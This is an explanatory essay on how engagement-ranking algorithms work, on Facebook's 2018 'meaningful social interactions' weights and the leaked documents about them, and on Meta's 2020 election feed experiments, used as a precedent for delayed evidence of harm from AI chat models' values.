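# Social media ranking algorithms as a precedent for delayed and disputed evidence of harm from AI models' values

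## How engagement ranking works and what judging by results requires

Engagement-based ranking orders posts by the predicted chance that a user will click, like, comment, share or keep watching. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X (Twitter until 2023) all use some form of it, so it largely determines what billions of people see first when they open an app. Critics blame it for hostility between political camps and poor mental health among teenagers. The companies reject much of this, and researchers still disagree about how large either effect is. Warnings circulated for years before anyone outside the companies had the evidence to argue the matter in journals, in court or before regulators. Writers on artificial intelligence now cite that delay, which they commonly put at roughly a decade, as a precedent, because the developers of chat models also make choices that reach very large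 numbers of people, and outsiders may again learn the effects late.

How far the precedent holds depends on what a ranking system does, and on how anyone could find out what it does to people.

### From a pile of posts to a feed

The simple alternative to a ranked feed is a chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, without prediction. Its weakness is that there can be more posts than people have time to read. When Instagram announced its ranked feed in *See Posts you Care About First in your Feed* (2016), it reported that people missed 70 percent of their feeds on average. Facebook (2021) reported in a technical account of its ranking system that the average user had more than 1,000 posts waiting each day.

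*How does News Feed predict what you want to see?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021), written by three Facebook managers, explains Facebook's ranking system through an imaginary user, Juan. Since he last logged in, two friends have posted a photo and a video, a page he follows has published an article, and his cooking group has added four recipes. The software gathers these posts as candidates, along with older ones that Juan never saw and ones he did see that his friends have since begun to discuss. A fast, crude model then narrows them to about 500. Other platforms draw from a wider pool. Twitter said in 2023 that it drew about 1,500 candidates from hundreds of millions of posts, and that on average half of the candidates came from accounts the user did not follow.

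Next, machine-learning models estimate the probability that Juan will take each of several actions on each remaining post. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who wrote a 2023 guide to these systems for the Knight First Amendment Institute, summarized the method as looking at what people similar to Juan did when they saw similar posts. The software relies mostly on records of past behaviour. Meta, Facebook's parent company, says it uses over 100 prediction models for the Facebook feed. The documentation that X (2026) released with its code lists fifteen predicted actions, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on a post, and blocking its author.

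The system then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the products:

score = sum over actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

It sorts the posts by score, highest first, and makes some last adjustments, for instance to keep three videos from appearing in a row.

Changing the weights can change the order of posts, even when the predictions stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Juan has a 20% chance of liking the running video and a 2% chance of commenting on it, while for the Milky Way article the chances are 5% and 6%. If a like and a comment both carry a weight of 1, the video scores 0.22 and the article 0.11, so the video ranks first. If a comment carries a weight of 5 instead, the video scores 0.30 and the article 0.35, so the article ranks first. Weights can also be negative. On X, a high predicted chance that the user will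 block, mute or report pushes a post down.

The company chooses the weight for each kind of engagement. A user's later behaviour can show whether a predicted probability was accurate, but not whether a comment should count as much as five likes. Facebook wrote that it used surveys for guidance, asking people how meaningful they found an interaction or whether a post was worth their time. Surveys are a reasonable guide, but staff still have to decide which questions to ask and how much the replies should count. The public learned the weights Facebook used after its 2018 overhaul only through leaked documents.

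The Knight First Amendment Institute guide gives a practical reason for ranking by engagement. Companies may care about revenue, user satisfaction and civic life, but none of these goals provides feedback on whether a particular post belonged at the top of a particular feed. Clicks do, so engagement serves as a stand-in for the larger goals. Engineers know its limits and add corrections to it. Engagement is also hard to predict, since users on most platforms engage with less than 1% of the posts recommended to them. The systems do better in the aggregate, at predicting what will appeal to large numbers of people or to a particular niche.

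Outsiders learned these details slowly. When Twitter released its code in 2023, it became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, according to Narayanan's second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In August 2026 X also released the parameters that weigh the different signals, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. X withheld the systems that use its AI model Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, saying spammers would exploit them.

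### When ranked feeds arrived

Facebook was the first large network to rank its feed, but published accounts disagree on the year, partly because the change was gradual. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Instagram wants to change your news feed* gives 2009, and Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Instagram Reordering Chronological Feed* (2016) gives 2011. In 2010 Facebook used EdgeRank, a formula with hand-set factors for how close the user was to the poster, the type of item (photos counted for more than text) and its age. The feed was still roughly newest-first. Machine learning later replaced EdgeRank, and the 2018 overhaul followed.

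YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click until 2012, when it switched to expected watch time because click-chasing had filled the site with lurid thumbnails. Twitter introduced its ranked timeline on 10 February 2016 (Chapman, 2016, *Twitter lets hot tweets rise to top of timelines*). At first Twitter presented it as a setting users could turn on, with the selected tweets still in reverse chronological order. About five weeks later the company switched everyone over, according to Morris (2016) in *What Does Twitter’s Algorithmic Feed Mean for Social Marketing?*. Instagram announced its change on 15 March 2016, and Owen (2016) reported that all users had the new feed by 7 June.

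The length of the "decade" depends on the starting date. Counting from Facebook in 2009 gives a delay seven years longer than counting from Instagram in 2016, and a critic of Facebook's 2018 formula should count from 2018.

### Measuring a small effect

Comparing heavy and light users of social media reveals little about its effects. The two groups differ in age, politics, free time and other ways, and unhappiness may just as easily be a cause of scrolling as a result of it. Researchers therefore prefer randomised experiments. They randomly assign volunteers to a treatment group, which receives a change, or a control group, which carries on as before. With enough people, the groups are alike on average in everything else, so a later difference between them reflects the change, apart from chance variation. Some experiments replace the ranked feed with a chronological one. Others, called deactivation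 studies, pay randomly chosen users to leave a platform for a time and compare them with users who stay.

Researchers usually report the difference in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ on an outcome, because this gives effects a common unit. For example, the feeling thermometer is a survey question that asks people to rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). If ratings of the opposing party have an SD of 20 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is 2 points and an effect of 0.03 SD is 0.6 points.

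Small effects need large samples, because random differences between the groups can easily drown them. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number of people required in each is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

where d is the effect in SD. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5% test, which accepts a 5% risk of announcing an effect, in either direction, when there is none. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d if it is real. Since d enters as a square, halving the effect quadruples the sample.

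| True effect | Change on the thermometer (SD of 20) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 4 points | about 390 |
| 0.1 SD | 2 points | about 1,570 |
| 0.05 SD | 1 point | about 6,280 |
| 0.03 SD | 0.6 points | about 17,400 |

At $100 per participant, the experiment to detect an effect of 0.1 SD would cost about $314,000 in payments alone, and the one for 0.03 SD about $3.5 million. Surveying people before as well as after would cut the required sample by nearly two thirds if their first and second answers correlate at 0.8. If only half of the treatment group sticks to the assigned feed, however, the measured effect halves and the sample has to quadruple.

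An experiment that is too small for its question tends to produce a null result, and researchers then cannot tell whether there is no effect or the experiment missed it. Suppose a study with 500 people per group finds a difference of 0.02 SD. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about −0.10 to +0.14 SD. This is evidence against a large harm, but it is compatible with a small harm, no effect, or a small benefit. Reading "no significant effect" as "no effect" would therefore be a mistake, as is dismissing a null result when its interval is narrow enough to rule out the effect one had claimed.

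People also dispute whether 0.03 SD is large enough to matter. A shift of that size for everyone would move the typical person from the 50th to about the 51st percentile, which nobody would notice in a friend. But the average would also be 0.03 SD if 3% of users shifted by a full SD and the rest not at all, which would be a different kind of finding. The average alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

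Even large, careful experiments on individuals can miss network effects, the changes that appear only when many users, authors and publishers face a new ranking rule together. When researchers change the feeds of a few thousand volunteers, everyone else on the platform stays under the old rule, including the politicians and publishers who write for it. The Knight First Amendment Institute guide stresses that ranking also affects what people post. American politicians, for example, learned to be less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention.

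The companies can run large tests far more easily than university researchers, since they can vary the feeds of millions of users at little cost, but they have shared little of what they learned. In 2023, Narayanan knew of only two published studies in which major platform companies had examined the effects of their own algorithms.

### Legitimacy by results

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two reasons why people might accept an authority, and applied the distinction to the European Union in *Governing in Europe* (1999). Input legitimacy comes from giving the people affected a say in decisions, and an elected parliament relies mainly on this. When people accept an authority because its decisions have good results, it has output legitimacy, which is the main kind an independent, unelected central bank relies on.

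Scharpf wrote about governments, and applying his terms to a company stretches them, but the case Facebook's staff made for ranking closely fits the second type. Lada and colleagues described the goal as long-term value for users. Users did not vote on the weights. They had modest input through answering surveys, hiding posts and, in later versions, opening a separate tab with the newest posts first. The objection that the question of legitimacy doesn't arise, because a feed is a product and dissatisfied customers may leave, works fairly well for harms users can notice. It works badly for slow harms they cannot detect in themselves, and for political hostility, which also reaches people who have no account.

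An authority that asks to be judged by results needs results that other people can see, trace to its decisions, and act on in time. Central banks come reasonably close. Statistical offices publish inflation figures every month, economists have workable (if contested) methods for estimating how much of a change came from interest rates, and the bank can alter its rate at the next meeting. The evidence on social media ranking is worse on all three counts. The companies run the most informative experiments internally. Effects on attitudes or mood may be small, and they are hard to separate from the effects of elections, pandemics and other events. A study that takes years to run and publish may describe a formula that the company has since replaced.

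These conditions affect when a delay counts as over. A harm claim is publicly contestable when outsiders have enough evidence to argue for or against it before a journal, court or regulator. This takes much less evidence than proof does. A contestable claim can still turn out to be false, and a well-made null result helps make a claim contestable as much as a positive finding does. The time from first warning to contestability is therefore different from the time from first warning to agreement. There is still no agreement on the claims about polarization and teenage mental health.

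The developers of chat models make choices comparable to Facebook's weights, though these are harder to locate. A model's expressed values are the priorities, judgements and attitudes that show in what it says, recommends or refuses. Some of them come from the text on which the developer first trains the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer then shows people pairs of answers and asks which is better, trains a second model to predict those ratings, and adjusts the chat model to earn higher predicted ratings. Companies also write down how their models should behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic in the constitution for its Claude models, and they can have a model grade answers against such a text. The predicted rating has roughly the same role as the predicted engagement score in a feed, and the company decides whose ratings count and what the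 written rules contain. The outcome is spread across billions of numerical parameters instead of a short list of weights. Outsiders can read a published specification to learn what the developer intended, but they have to test the model's answers to learn which values it expresses.

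## Facebook's 2018 ranking change and the documents leaked in 2021

### Warnings before 2018

Public warnings began within a few years of the first ranked feeds. In 2011 Eli Pariser, an activist who had led the American campaign group MoveOn, argued in *The Filter Bubble* that personalised software was hiding disagreement from its users. Links from his conservative friends had vanished from his Facebook feed, apparently because he clicked more on links from liberal ones. He had also asked two friends to search Google for "BP" during the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, and one got news of the spill while the other got investment information. Pariser could not tell how typical these anecdotes were. In 2015 Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, researchers at Facebook, reported in *Science* on about ten million American users. They found that ranking modestly reduced the news these users saw from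 the other political side, and that the users' own choices of friends and links reduced it too.

Facebook's early experiments were better evidence that the site could influence people, though the effects were small. The Atlantic (2017) traced the knowledge that Facebook could affect elections to a 2012 paper in *Nature*, in which a team from the University of California, San Diego and Facebook reported that an "I Voted" button had slightly raised turnout. In 2014 Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the "emotional contagion" experiment. For one week in January 2012, Facebook's software had withheld some emotional posts from the feeds of about 689,000 users. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words in their own posts, by about 0.1 percentage points, or 0.02 SD. The experiment was randomised, but it measured users' words, not their moods. Most of the public anger was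 about Facebook not asking users for consent.

After the 2016 US presidential election, the argument shifted to false news. BuzzFeed News counted about 8.7 million shares, reactions and comments on the twenty most successful false election stories in the last three months of the campaign, against about 7.4 million for the top twenty stories from major news sites. These counts did not measure how many people believed the stories or changed their votes because of them. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, at first called the idea that false stories had swayed the election "pretty crazy". The backlash over foreign and domestic propaganda continued anyway (Mother Jones, 2020).

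In late 2017, two people who had helped build Facebook criticized it publicly. Sean Parker, its first president, said in November that its creators had knowingly exploited a weakness in human psychology. Chamath Palihapitiya, a former vice president for user growth, told a Stanford audience that the feedback loops he had worked on were tearing society apart. Both men could speak with authority about the designers' intentions, but neither offered data on the design's effects. Facebook replied that Palihapitiya had left more than six years earlier. None of these critics, inside or outside the company, had published the weights in the ranking formula, which Facebook was about to change.

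### A new goal for the feed

On 11 January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", which staff shortened to MSI. Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the software would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and rank those higher. Posts from friends and family would come ahead of public content. Pages, the public profiles of publishers, businesses and politicians, would lose reach, and those that drew few comments would probably lose the most. According to Fortune (2018), Zuckerberg told his product teams to aim for interactions instead of relevant content, and he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result.

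Facebook justified the change with research on well-being. According to Refinery29's (2018) summary, people who scrolled without interacting ended up in a worse mood, while people who commented on or reacted to friends' posts felt closer to those friends.

Facebook also had a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that users would eventually leave. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, the Wall Street Journal article that first described the change from leaked documents, called this the less publicised motive. It was already partly public, since WGBH (2018) had reported within weeks of the launch that Zuckerberg considered time spent interacting "more profitable" than passive viewing. The two motives are compatible, and the second is weak evidence that the first was insincere.

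Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the leaked documents, describes how the team arrived at its weights. It had just over a month. Staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also drew on experiments in which some posts received a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how much more people would post after getting each kind of feedback. The scale for the first half of 2018 gave:

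- 1 point for a like
- 5 points for an emoji reaction, or for a reshare without added text
- 30 points for a "significant" comment, message or reshare, which for a comment meant at least five distinct words or so

Facebook then multiplied the total by a number that depended on the relationship between the people involved, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. The published accounts agree on these main weights. They differ on replies to event invitations, which Metz puts at 15 points and Hagey and Horwitz at 5 or 30 depending on the kind of reply. A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the change was not a "sea change", because earlier formulas had also counted likes, comments and shares. She also said the company had run three tests before launch.

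Suppose a user's feed contains a friend's photo of a new dog and another friend's furious post about a local politician. The probabilities below are invented, and the example treats the MSI points as ranking weights, although the real formula used thousands of other signals.

| Predicted action | Weight | Dog photo: chance | Dog photo: points | Angry post: chance | Angry post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
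| Like | 1 | 30% | 0.30 | 4% | 0.04 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 2% | 0.10 | 8% | 0.40 |
| Long comment | 30 | 1% | 0.30 | 3% | 0.90 |
| Score | | | 0.70 | | 1.34 |

If every action had a weight of 1, the photo would score 0.33 and the angry post 0.15. Under the 2018 weights, the angry post scores nearly twice as much as the photo, although the user is far less likely to respond to it. Two thirds of its score comes from a 3% chance of a long comment, and the formula gives the same weight to a comment that consoles a friend as to one that insults him. The relationship multiplier would reduce the angry post's score to 0.40, below the photo's, if its author were a stranger, and to 0.67, just below the photo's, if he were only a fellow group member. The formula therefore favoured friends, as Mosseri had promised, but it also favoured friends whose posts started arguments.

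### What staff and political parties reported

The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 found that it had slowed the fall in comments and, for the most part, raised the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz write that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz cites a note from November 2019 according to which people spent more time looking at their feeds during 2018. The two accounts may be based on different measures. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. In surveys in the summer of 2018, however, many said that the quality of their feeds had declined.

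The first complaint about divisive content to reach senior staff seems to have come from Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, who wrote to a Facebook official in the autumn of 2018 that the new ranking rewarded the most divisive things publishers made. He cited a BuzzFeed post mocking white people, which had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while the company's videos and its articles on animals or self-care struggled. Peretti had a stake in the ranking, since BuzzFeed depended on Facebook traffic and had lost 13% of its visitors in the first half of the year. Facebook's analysts checked his claim. A memo of November 2018, *Does Facebook reward outrage?*, reported that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the pattern also held more widely among 13 other popular publishers and domains. This correlation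 doesn't show that the ranking caused the pattern, because a story about something dreadful might well attract both clicks and angry comments under any formula.

Facebook's data scientists also found that misinformation, "toxicity" and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. They concluded that the heavy weight the ranking gave reshares was amplifying the angriest voices.

In April 2019 a Facebook research team reported that several European political parties said the 2018 change had made politics worse, because engagement with positive and policy posts had collapsed while attacks still spread. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. The researchers had heard similar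 complaints from Taiwan and India. This is a network effect, because the politicians changed what they wrote for all their readers.

The Polish complaint is one of the few that outsiders have checked. Stars and Stripes (2021), reprinting a Washington Post report from Warsaw, describes an analysis of party pages by Dominik Batorski, who co-founded the analytics firm Sotrender. After 2018 negative posts were more likely to get many shares, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. This fits the parties' account. But the opposition party Civic Platform had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost an election, and the main page of the governing Law and Justice party became more positive after 2018. Batorski could see only official pages, and much of the campaigning happened elsewhere. The incentive probably did change, but the evidence that parties in general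 became more negative in response is weaker.

Mainstream parties also had reason to blame the algorithm for the success of radical rivals. The far-right Confederation party, which had the largest Facebook following of any Polish party but only 11 members of parliament, was content with the algorithm.

### Fixes proposed and adopted

Employees proposed remedies from early 2019 onwards. The table draws on Hagey and Horwitz, Metz, and *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post account of the debate over emoji weights.

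| When | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Demote posts that attract disproportionately angry reactions | Launched, but its reach and effects are unclear |
| April 2019 | Slow "deep reshares", which reach people with no tie to the original author | Unclear |
| From July 2019 | Cut "angry", "wow" and "haha" to the value of a like, or to nothing | No worldwide launch, after a last-minute reversal |
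| Spring 2020 | Stop boosting civic and health posts for their predicted spread down a chain of reshares ("downstream MSI") | Launched |
| April 2020 | Extend the downstream fix to other subjects | Zuckerberg open to tests, but not to a launch at a material cost in MSI |
| 2020 | Reduce all emoji reactions to 1.5 points | Launched |
| About 1 October 2020 | Reduce "angry" to 0, raise "love" and "sad" to 2, ignore one-character comments | Launched |
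| August 2021 | Give less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts | Gradual expansion of tests |

Emoji reactions had been worth five likes since 2017, before the MSI change, and Facebook had already cut them to four in 2018. Some staff opposed treating anger differently. One called it a core human emotion, and another pointed out that protest movements against corrupt regimes may need posts that make people angry. According to Metz, when making the final choice, the team asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

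After Facebook cut the angry emoji's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and that their activity on the platform didn't change. This is among the strongest findings in the leaked documents because it comes from an actual change. It also undermines the assumption behind much of the earlier resistance, that reducing harmful content would reduce engagement. But Facebook changed other weights at about the same time, so it is difficult to attribute these results to the angry emoji alone.

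Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You*, a rebuttal of the Washington Post's framing, objects that the extra points went to all five new emojis, not just anger. The objection is fair, and Merrill and Oremus's own figures support it. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "love" 11 billion times. At five points each, "love" generated about 55 billion points a week and "angry" about 2 billion, so the weights lifted posts that drew "love" far more than posts that drew "angry". But Facebook's own researchers found that angry clicks were "much more frequent" on the worst political and health posts.

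The emoji was probably a smaller problem than the weight on comments. Under the October 2020 reaction weights, with a long comment still weighted at 30, the angry post outscores the dog photo by 0.94 to 0.64. Demotions also did little to some posts. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. Most posts scored a few hundred, but a handful reached a billion, and halving a billion still left a post at the top of the feed.

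### How the documents became public

Outsiders had suspected some of this before the 2021 leak. In 2019 Owen described a report by the tracking company NewsWhip, which found that divisive topics such as abortion and guns had risen on Facebook since the ranking change and that the angry reaction dominated many pages. She noted that such content might have risen anyway. In May 2020, according to Social Media Today's *Has Facebook made use more divided*, the Wall Street Journal reported that executives had largely shelved internal research from 2018 on how the company's algorithms exploited people's attraction to divisiveness. That story also relied on leaks, but it had far less effect than the 2021 leak.

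Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on Facebook's Civic Integrity team, took more than 1,300 internal documents with her when she left. The Wall Street Journal began publishing articles based on them in September 2021, and the one on the 2018 change appeared on 15 September. Her lawyers filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, accusing the company of misleading investors. Haugen revealed her name on *60 Minutes* on 3 October and testified to a US Senate subcommittee two days later. By the time she appeared before British lawmakers on 25 October, a consortium of 17 US news organisations was publishing stories from redacted copies. Facebook's parent company renamed itself Meta that week. The leaked material, which also covered the company's research on teenage Instagram users, runs to more than ten thousand pages according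 to CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed*.

Up to this point, journalists had chosen what the public read. The documents came out slowly. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* (Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues) lists the batches that the technology site Gizmodo published from April 2022 after checking them for private information. The batches include the report on how political parties had responded to the 2018 change. Harvard opened a searchable archive of more than 800 documents on 18 October 2023, according to The Journalist's Resource.

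Evidence about the 2018 formula leaked three years and eight months after its launch. The outrage memo was already circulating within Facebook ten months after launch, so for most of that time the company had evidence that outsiders lacked. The claim that the evidence took a decade depends on counting from Pariser's book, published ten years before the leak, but Pariser complained that people saw too little of the other side, whereas the 2021 dispute was about rewarding people for attacking it.

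### Meta's reply

Facebook first responded publicly in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (Clegg, 2021). Nick Clegg, then its vice president of global affairs, denied that the company wilfully ignored inconvenient findings from its own research. He accused the Journal of "cherry-picking" quotations and argued that rejecting a proposed improvement doesn't prove indifference, because some proposals have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits.

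In September 2021 outsiders could hardly test the charge of selective reading, because they didn't have the documents. The later releases give it some support. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) quotes an employee's presentation from May 2018 titled "Is Ranking Good?". The employee answered "probably", and called the evidence that people prefer ranked feeds to chronological ones nearly universal, but argued that ranking also devalued friendship and helped bad content spread. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. The record looks like an argument among employees, and a newspaper that quotes only one side will make the company look more certain of its guilt than it was. Clegg's defence is weaker for the downstream fix. Zuckerberg was considering a tested remedy, already in use for civic and health posts, and would extend it only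 if MSI did not suffer materially.

Facebook's second reply was that it was not the chief cause of polarization. In *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo sent to staff just before the *60 Minutes* broadcast, the company argued that American polarization had been rising for decades before social media existed, that polarization had fallen in several countries where social media use is high, and that polarizing content also circulates on messaging apps that don't rank anything. These are good arguments against Facebook being the chief cause, but they are little help in judging whether the 2018 formula made polarization somewhat worse. A country's polarization could fall for other reasons even while Facebook was increasing it. The company even conceded in the memo that, after the change, people were more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme opinions.

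The leaked documents don't settle whether the 2018 change affected affective polarization. Much of the material records what employees believed and what politicians told them. Some of it is correlational, like the link between angry reactions and misinformation. The experiments are better evidence, but the ones that reporters described mostly measured what appeared in feeds and how much people clicked. To show an effect on polarization, Facebook would have had to assign users to different formulas and then ask how they felt about the other party. Reporters mentioned no such result in their coverage of the 2018 change.

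Outside researchers have since tried to measure the change's effects from public posts. *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022) found that local Republican parties pulled far ahead of local Democratic ones in interactions near the end of 2018. It suggested that the new ranking may have doubled the Republicans' total shares relative to the Democrats' in the first half of 2019, even though the Democrats posted more. Prominent Republicans had complained to Facebook in June 2018, before this jump, about how its changes treated conservatives. However, the jump came many months after the January launch, so it is uncertain whether the new ranking caused it.

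Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, collected lists of the pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed, and classified about 187 million posts from a sample of those pages and groups. They then used the trend before January 2018 to project the political share of posts without the ranking change. The actual share was 15.5% higher than projected in the first year and 22.1% higher by the fourth. These are relative figures, so a 15.5% rise would take a share of 18% to about 21%. The share rose because there were fewer posts on other subjects, while the number of political posts barely changed.

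The study concludes from this that the formula filtered non-political posts out of people's feeds. But its data cover what pages and groups published, not what Facebook showed, so the finding fits better with publishers giving up on posts that no longer reached anyone. The study acknowledges that it measured only potential exposure and that elections, the pandemic and other Facebook changes could have contributed, and it describes the result as directional evidence. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2024) ran into the same problem when it compared long-run news engagement with the 2018 weights, and concluded that determining the weights' effect would require more detailed data.

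## Meta's 2020 election experiments and the dispute over their null results

Facebook ran several experiments with outside academics around the November 2020 US presidential election to test whether its feed affects polarization. The experiments greatly altered people's feeds but had almost no effect on their political attitudes. Meta has cited the results in its defence. Critics reply that the experiments were too short and too narrow to detect the harm in question, and that one compared the wrong feeds.

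### Who ran the study

Talia Jomini Stroud, a communication scholar at the University of Texas at Austin, and Joshua Tucker, a political scientist at New York University, led the outside team of the U.S. 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study and chose 15 more academics to join them. Meta paid for the research, and the academics took no money for their work. However, the disclosures in Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, list nine academic authors with other ties to the company, such as grants, consulting fees or shares.

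Meta and the academics designed the project together. The lead academics had the final say over the text of the papers and over the analysis plan, which they registered publicly before they had any data. Meta gave up the right to block a result, though it could still refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. Some of the academics wanted to test new feed designs that might reduce polarization, but Meta declined, so the experiments could only remove or reduce things that already existed.

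Meta also held the data. According to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, another paper from the project, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, Meta's staff wrote the code that turned raw records into data that social scientists could analyse. The academics reviewed and approved that code, sometimes while a Meta researcher ran it on a shared screen, but they never had the raw records of individual users.

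Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's independent observer. He attended more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews. In *Science* in 2023 he called the studies rigorous and trustworthy but advised against using the project as a model, because the academics had only "independence by permission". He explained the phrase to Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, with the example of a team that had asked Meta for data on who follows whom and been refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said that network data would have been possible and that another team was using a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully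 but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

The order of publication raised a similar doubt. The team planned 17 papers, and Meta's researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments early. They had told Wagner that these experiments were probably the least likely to show large effects. An innocent explanation is that experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal.

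None of this gives much reason to distrust the numbers, since the academics chose the analysis methods in advance and controlled the text. Meta's influence over which questions were studied and which answers the public heard first is more worrying.

### Three changes to the feed

In August and September 2020, Meta placed invitations to join the experiments at the top of users' feeds. Volunteers answered two surveys before the experiments began and up to three afterwards. From 24 September to 23 December, a control group kept its normal feed while other volunteers saw one of three altered versions.

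One experiment, led by Andrew Guess, gave some users a chronological feed and had a sample of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton University, 2023). A second experiment removed every reshared post from people's Facebook feeds. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, gives 193,880 consenting users for it, but that is probably the pool of volunteers rather than this experiment's sample. A third experiment demoted posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*). It covered 23,377 people, and Meta demoted these posts as strongly as it could without leaving some feeds nearly empty.

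| Facebook outcome | Normal feed | Chronological feed | No reshares | Fewer like-minded sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | | Much lower | Slightly lower | No significant change |
| Posts from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Posts from opposing sources | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
| Posts from untrustworthy sources | | Up by more than two thirds | Down | Down |
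| Effect on affective polarization | | Under 0.03 SD, not significant | Under 0.03 SD, not significant | Under 0.03 SD, not significant |

The chronological feed nearly halved the share of uncivil posts but raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources, though each kind made up only about 3% of the normal feed. It also contained more political content and, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023), more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Users who were switched to the chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube.

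Demoting like-minded sources raised the share of politically neutral sources from 25.6% to 35.9%, a larger increase than for opposing sources. Participants also became more likely to react to or comment on the like-minded posts they still saw, which suggests that part of the demand for such posts comes from users themselves.

Removing reshares was the only feed change that clearly affected what people knew. It cut the amount of political news in the feed, and participants' knowledge of recent news fell by 0.07 SD. Reshares spread both reliable news and rubbish, so removing them also removes some reliable news. Iyer notes that the drop appeared among the participants but not in the estimate weighted to represent Facebook users.

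The experiments had little effect on attitudes. The chronological feed had no significant effect on affective polarization, issue polarization or political participation. Without reshares, people's trust in the media, belief in the election's legitimacy and support for political violence stayed about the same. Nyhan and colleagues tested eight attitudes and found seven effects of 0.03 SD or less. The eighth, on how consistently people's votes and views of candidates matched their ideology, was a nonsignificant increase of 0.056 SD, the opposite of what the echo-chamber theory predicts. None of the 272 subgroup effects they tested (by ideology, digital literacy and so on) was significant after correction for the number of tests.

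These are good null results because Nyhan and colleagues could detect an effect on affective polarization as small as 0.019 SD. With about 11,700 people per group, the simple formula for sample size gives a smallest detectable effect of about 0.037 SD. The study could detect smaller effects largely, it seems, because it adjusted for participants' answers from before the experiment.

The project's remaining paper of July 2023 was descriptive, and tracked the political news that 208 million American users could have seen, saw and clicked on. Liberals and conservatives were already segregated in the stories available to them, more so in the stories they saw, and most in the stories they clicked on. Both the ranking and people's choices of what to follow contributed to this. The pages and groups people followed were more segregated than their networks of friends.

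### Leaving the platforms for six weeks

The deactivation study tested a bigger change than any new ranking rule. Allcott and colleagues paid 27% of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users $150 each to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. The rest got $25 to stay off for one week, so the comparison covers the other five. The six-week group's daily use fell by about 83%. People who left Facebook moved about a quarter of the time they had spent in its app to other social media and news apps.

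Leaving Facebook lowered an index of political participation by 0.167 SD, and leaving Instagram lowered it by 0.090 SD, mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. Turnout did not change significantly. Leaving Facebook also reduced people's ability to tell real news events from invented ones by 0.098 SD. It may have made them slightly better at rejecting false claims circulating at the time (0.042 SD), but this result was not significant after correction.

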